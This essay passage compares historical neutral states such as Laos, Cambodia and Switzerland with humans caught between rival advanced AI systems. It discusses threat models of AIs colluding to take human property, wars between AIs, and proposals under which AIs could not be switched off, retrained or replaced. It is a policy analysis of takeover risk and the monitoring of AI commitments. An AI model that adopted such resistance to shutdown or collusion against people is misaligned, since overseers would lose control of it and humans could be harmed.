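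Cambodia's neutrality is easier to defend, because most Cambodians had about fifteen years of peace under Sihanouk and lost it within weeks of Lon Nol's break with the Vietnamese communists. Joining Hanoi openly would have invited an American attack much earlier, and joining Washington would probably have brought on Lon Nol's war several years sooner.

Even so, Sihanouk may have conceded more than he had to. He could not have removed the camps, but he could have refused to let arms through his port. When he suspended the shipments in May 1969, Hanoi did not attack him for it. Refusing them in 1966, when his relations with Washington were at their worst, would have been riskier.

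### The Swiss vote of 2026

Even in Switzerland, people still disagree about what neutrality requires. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government adopted European Union sanctions against Russia, and critics said a neutral country should not have done so. Members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party and an allied group, Pro Suisse, launched an initiative to write stricter neutrality into the constitution. According to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026), the initiative would have made neutrality "perpetual and armed" and barred cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. It would also have banned sanctions on belligerents, except UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions.

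On 27 September 2026, 70.15 per cent of voters rejected the initiative, according to the FDFA. Every canton voted against it, and Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026) puts turnout at about 47 per cent. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said that this was not a vote against neutrality. Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* concludes that voters accept that the government can adapt neutrality, but it also attributes the defeat partly to distrust of the initiative's backers.

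Both sides in the campaign wanted Switzerland to remain neutral, and neither proposed letting foreign armies use its territory. They disagreed about economic pressure and military cooperation, where the Hague rules leave a neutral state considerable freedom. But Swiss voters can decide only their own country's policy, not whether other governments regard it as neutral. In August 2022 Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral.

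## Whether declared neutrality would protect humans between rival AI systems

Some writers on AI hope that humans could live safely among AI systems much more capable than themselves if many such systems hold one another in check. If no single AI can dominate, the AIs will need rules to keep the peace, and the same rules might protect humans' lives and property. Humans would only have to stay out of a contest between AIs, not win it, as Laos and Cambodia tried to stay out of the war in Vietnam.

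### Why a balance of power might protect humans

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that law would protect humans better than trying to give AIs the right values. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* considers robots that gain power gradually and obey the law at each step. Hanson sees no more reason for them to exterminate humans than for humans to exterminate retirees today. Retirees produce little and could not defend their savings by force, but others leave them alone for fear of what would happen if the law broke down. *Chalmers Reply #2* adds that the institutions that keep the peace among AIs should also keep it between AIs and humans. AIs could abolish a separate court for humans without losing any protection of their own.

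Guive Assadi, who works for the AI company Mechanize, gave a newer version of the argument on the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). The other 49 American states have enough votes to change the constitution and seize all the property in Alaska, which he values at about a trillion dollars. He thinks they refrain because everyone would then worry about being next, and people who may lose what they earn have little reason to work or invest. Similarly, he expects that if the strongest AIs proposed to take everything from humans because humans no longer did useful work, weaker AIs would object, since newer models would one day make them useless too.

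Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to have property rights, but for a different reason. They argue that present law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off at peace. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, continued trade might be worth more to them than war. This plan works best if AIs want to hire humans. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib accepts that the wages could be too low to live on. Assadi's version does not depend on humans having jobs, because they could live off land and shares.

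All these arguments assume there will be many powerful AIs. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether that would be safer than having one. Suppose each new AI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values. If a single AI takes control, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of a good outcome. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and humans could also join coalitions, as small states do. But this comparison holds only if each AI's chance is independent. If developers train their AIs by similar methods, one mistake could affect nearly all of them, and a large population would then be little safer than a single AI.

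A balance might also never form. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first powerful AI defeats the second if

attack time < lag time + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI's development is behind the first's. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a rival that is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to build a defence will be ready on day 18 and survive. If the rival is 60 days behind and an attack takes 6 days, it has no chance. In one of their examples, the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days, and the probability of a single winner is at least 92 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the hope depends on a close race.

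### The objection that AIs would leave humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI, expects that many AIs would be as dangerous to humans as one. He argues that twenty superintelligences with different goals would find it natural to cooperate with each other but not with humanity. They might be able to read each other's code and confirm that a promise was sincere. Humans could not check code that complex or offer the AIs similar proof of their own intentions. The AIs could therefore agree to divide up what humans own instead of fighting over it.

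Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, compares humans to the peoples Europe colonised. The European powers fought each other constantly, but they divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves more or less peacefully. An African or Asian leader who relied on European treaties and balance of power for protection would have made a disastrous mistake.

On AXRP, Assadi replied to this comparison that conquerors rarely took everything or killed everyone. Spain gave the Aztec royal family noble status, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. He accepted that Tasmania, where British settlement destroyed nearly the whole Aboriginal population, is close to what the critics fear. But he attributed this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared property system, whereas AIs would start out inside the human system.

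Assadi's examples are not very reassuring. Conquerors kept royal families because the families were useful for governing, and most of their subjects had no such value. The Cherokee example is even worse for his argument. They adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one, as President Thomas Jefferson had encouraged, but President Andrew Jackson took their land anyway. Assadi calls this irrational because it taught other tribes never to trust the United States. He may be right, but joining the stronger side's system did not protect the Cherokee from that side's mistakes.

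The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that property rights are hard to restore once someone breaks them. He imagined 200 AIs, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property. The chance that at least one would do so is 63 per cent. Assadi suggested that the other AIs might stop the offender to protect the system as a whole.

The critics assume that the AIs could divide the spoils without fighting over them. If the AIs could not, Yudkowsky's prediction would fail, but humans would not necessarily be safe.

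### How rivals can ruin a bystander without cooperating

North Vietnam and the United States both wanted to keep the war in Laos quiet, but they never agreed to divide the country and otherwise worked against each other until 1973. Their struggle caused the damage to Laos. The understanding between Kennedy and Khrushchev kept the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union but did not protect the villages on the Plain of Jars.

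The two cases suggest an argument with three premises:

1. The rivals need something that lies among the bystanders, such as a road, a port or a power supply.
2. Nobody can punish a rival for using it.
3. The bystanders' losses have little or no effect on what the rivals choose to do.

If all three are true, the rivals may ruin the bystanders without cooperating or wishing them harm. The payoff model in the previous section gives the same result. This outcome is not certain, since most Cambodians lived in peace for years while North Vietnam was using their country.

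This is an inference from Laos and Cambodia, and nobody has tested it on AI systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein raise a similar concern when they warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs. They still prefer many AIs to one because they assume such wars would be rare. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, treats catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems as an existential risk and argues that making each system loyal to human goals would not be enough to remove it.

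Yudkowsky's objection is that AIs that are good at bargaining with each other may leave humans out, while the argument from Indochina applies to AIs that are bad at it and may fight with humans in the way. To be safe, humans need AIs that can keep the peace and also have a reason to include humans in it.

### What AIs would need from humans

The first premise looks true of AI for now. AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and cables. Humans build all of these and live around them. Assadi remarks that AIs would gain little from the matter in human bodies, because humans control far more matter outside them. AIs could still have reason to take that outside matter, just as North Vietnam wanted the land that Lao villagers lived on.

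Owning something the rivals need can also give a bystander bargaining power. Sihanouk could bargain with his port because he could close it, but the Lao government could not close the Ho Chi Minh Trail and so had no such leverage. Humans are in Sihanouk's position if they can shut off an AI's power supply and survive its response. Otherwise, they are in the Lao government's position.

Humans who cut the electricity to one AI and not to its rival have taken a side, which could end their neutrality. Threatening to do so could also provoke an attack. On AXRP, Salib said that an AI that already expects humans to turn it off has nothing to lose, so no further threat can deter it.

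AIs might eventually move their hardware to places where few people live, which would make human territory less useful to them and probably safer. But humans would also lose most of the bargaining power they get from controlling chips and electricity.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, describes another difference between AIs and states. Enemies often limit a war by observing boundaries that both sides can recognise, such as a border or a rule against bombing cities. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory for an enemy to spare in return. Goldstein is writing about war between AIs and humans, but a neutral country caught between rival AIs would have the same problem. The governments fighting in Indochina violated borders that were at least there to be observed, whereas an AI that ran on servers in thirty countries would have no front line for a neutral country to stay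 behind.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

A war between states has already shown that data centres in third countries can become targets. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a drone that came down nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed this, as Fortune (2026) and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that one failure does not stop the service, but Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, reports that the attacks badly impaired two of the UAE's three zones. People there could not use banking and food-delivery apps. More drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region later that month, according to The Nation Thailand's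 *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attacks and said the data centres supported American military and intelligence networks. Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* finds no public evidence that any military was using these buildings. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that another motive was to hurt the United States' Gulf allies. The Intercept (2026) reports that Iran also called sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and others "Enemy Technology Infrastructure".

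The UAE had said it was not a party to the war and would not let anyone use its territory, waters or airspace to attack Iran. But it hosted American forces at Al Dhafra air base, which made its position weaker than a true neutral's. Kudrin (2026) explains in *The U.S.-Iran War* that a government can hardly keep a permanent foreign base out of a war once the base's owner is fighting. Bahrain also hosted an American base, and Kudrin does not list it among the states that claimed to be outside the war. The attacks therefore do not show what would happen to a country with no foreign bases.

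They do support the first premise, because they show that computing hardware can bring a war into a country that has declared neutrality. Under the laws of war, a data centre becomes a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. Many experts hold that military use of part of a building can make the whole building a target, including servers that run banks. They disagree about whether the attacker must count damage to those civilian servers when judging if the attack is excessive. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that such strikes could spread a conflict to new countries.

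### How neutrality law treats networks

The 1907 Hague convention is more permissive about cables than about roads. Article 8 does not require a neutral state to stop belligerents from using telegraph or telephone cables or wireless equipment on its territory, whether the state or a private company owns them. If North Vietnam had sent orders to its troops over Lao telephone lines, Laos would not have had to cut them off. But Article 3 forbids a belligerent to set up its own military wireless station on neutral soil. It also forbids the military use of a station the belligerent built there before the war, unless the station was open for public messages.

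Governments have begun to apply these rules to computer networks, and they do not fully agree:

| State | Position on belligerents' use of networks in a neutral country |
|---|---|
| France | They may route an attack through the country if it has no effects there, but may not launch one from it |
| United States | They may generally use publicly available communications infrastructure |
| Denmark | They may not use infrastructure there to engage in acts of war |
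| Austria | They may send data through the country, but it must stop hostile activity that it knows about or should know about |
| Costa Rica | The neutral must not knowingly allow hostile use, but need only do what its means reasonably permit |

The FDFA, the Swiss foreign ministry, adds that a neutral state can close its airspace to particular aircraft but cannot pick out a belligerent's data in the same way. Austria also worries that a state would have to monitor its own citizens excessively to know everything that passes through its networks.

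Costa Rica's position is more lenient toward weak states than the strict duty in Article 5 of the Hague convention, but it doesn't solve a weak neutral's main problem. Under rule 153 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding guide by legal experts, if a neutral fails to end a belligerent's use of its networks, the other side may be entitled to act against those networks itself, within the limits of the UN Charter. The United States made a similar argument for entering Cambodia in 1970.

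An AI that planned attacks from a rented data centre in a neutral country would be harder to classify. Its data traffic would be like messages on a public cable, but the data centre itself would be more like a military base. The Czech government says that a neutral state may not let a belligerent use its infrastructure for military purposes, apart from open networks such as the internet. This rule would probably bar renting servers to a belligerent's military AI, though no court has decided the question.

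These rules apply to wars between states. An AI system cannot join the Hague convention, and humanity is not a state. If AIs fought for their own purposes, a human declaration of neutrality would have no standing in existing law and would protect people only if the AIs chose to respect it.

### Whether anyone could punish a violation

Hanson and Assadi expect other AIs to punish violators. There could be more candidates for that role than there were in Indochina, where the strongest outside powers all supported one side or the other. An AI outside the conflict could act as Britain did in 1870, when it promised to help defend Belgium if France or Prussia violated Belgian neutrality.

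Assadi's reason for AIs to intervene applies much better to theft than to war damage. If one AI seizes everything humans own because humans are useless, other AIs can see that the same might happen to them. But a third AI need not conclude that it is next when two others wreck a city while attacking each other's servers, and it might move its own servers away from the fighting instead. Other small countries in the 1960s had reason to worry about the treatment of Laos, but none went to war to stop it.

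AI commitments might be easier to verify than those of states. The ICC struggled to check North Vietnam's promise to leave Laos because it could not travel freely and was bound by a unanimity rule. An AI might let others inspect its code or install monitors that it could not switch off, which would make a promise to keep out of human power grids much easier to check.

But Goldstein thinks that bargains between AIs and humans would be especially fragile. Humans struggle to measure what an AI can do or to interpret how it works, so the two sides may disagree about who would win a war. Their relative power may also change quickly. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning today and will have an 80 per cent chance next year. It may accept a small share of resources now, but humans can expect it to demand more later, which gives them a reason to fight before it gets stronger. Rival AIs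 that improved at different speeds would have the same problem, and an agreement between them to respect human neutrality might not outlast the balance of power that produced it.

Verification could also strengthen Yudkowsky's objection. If only AIs can read the code, humans must rely on one AI to tell them whether another is keeping its commitments, and they need a reason to trust the first. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth. He also considers giving AIs physical territory, which would at least give both sides a border to respect.

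### Whether human losses would count

The third premise is the one AI developers could do most to make false. In the earlier payoff model, a rival stopped bombing if it gave even a small weight to the neutral's losses. An AI only partly loyal to human interests could therefore still be safe to live near, if the harm it would do to people was large compared with what it would gain.

The history of the bombing is a reason not to rely on this too much. American officials had some concern for Lao lives, and Ambassador Sullivan set limits on the bombing to protect civilians, but the campaign went on for years. An AI might likewise avoid some harms and accept others as necessary.

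Protection also depends on whether both rivals care about humans. If only one avoids harming them, the other has a reason to put its servers next to hospitals and apartment blocks. Humans would suffer fewer attacks, but an AI that did not care about them would be operating from their cities. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that a tenth of AIs might side with humanity, but those AIs would still have to choose between attacking servers near civilians and leaving them alone.

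### Whether humans would be neutral at all

The comparison with Laos also assumes that humans would stand outside the conflict. Today companies and governments direct AI systems and decide what they are for. If an American AI and a Chinese AI fought on behalf of their governments, Americans and Chinese would be belligerents, so a declaration of neutrality would make no sense for them. They would also have more control over the war than Lao villagers had.

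People in other countries could still be neutral, but humanity as a whole probably could not. No government can speak for everyone, and different groups would have reasons to support different AIs. Each AI could then offer money, weapons or protection to its human allies, as foreign powers did with the three Lao factions.

Human neutrality between AIs is easiest to imagine if the AIs no longer take orders from anyone. Proposals for AI property rights move in that direction. Under the plan Salib describes in his AXRP interview, companies could no longer direct an AI's work or switch it off at will. Humans would then be separate enough from the AIs to be truly neutral, but they would have given up much of their control over the AIs.

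### Forethought's plan for middle powers

The research group Forethought published a strategy in 2026 for countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which depend on AI that others develop. Forethought expects American companies to build superintelligence first and thinks the United States could then produce up to 99 per cent of the world's output. The plan does not recommend neutrality. It has two stages, and success at either would be enough.

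In the first stage, the middle powers would keep as much economic and military leverage as they can. They would host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best AI, invest in the companies that make it, and build factories and robots that AI needs to be productive. They would support the United States abroad, but keep open the option of selling chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington cut them off. Later they would demand "kill switches" to disable or destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promises.

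The second stage is a safeguard in case the United States pulls far ahead anyway. The middle powers would use their remaining leverage to have superintelligence built so that it refuses to help crush them. Forethought admits this would be extremely hard to verify. The safeguard would work only if the United States could not retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it with a more obedient one. Checking that would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting a computer program. The safeguard would also permanently hand political and military power to an AI, which Americans might consider insane.

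The first stage resembles Sihanouk's strategy of taking aid from both blocs and trying to make each worry about losing him to the other. His leverage was weak because Hanoi could use the Ho Chi Minh Trail instead of his port, and the United States had little to lose by bombing his border. Advanced chips are much harder to replace, at least for a few years. Forethought warns that the middle powers' leverage will shrink as the United States gets further ahead, so they should start bargaining early.

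The plan deals more directly with the three premises than a declaration of neutrality does. Kill switches are meant to make violators suffer losses, and an AI that refuses to crush weaker countries would have to take their interests into account. But a country able to destroy another's data centres is an obvious target for a first strike. Forethought itself lists a higher risk of war among the drawbacks of having several strong powers.

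A refusal to crush a country might also be too narrow. The United States bombed Laos with the prime minister's consent and never set out to conquer it. An AI could obey a rule against attacking Britain and still fight an enemy AI running in British data centres. To protect bystanders, the rule would have to cover the use of their territory and the damage done to them in a war against someone else, and the AIs on both sides would have to follow it.
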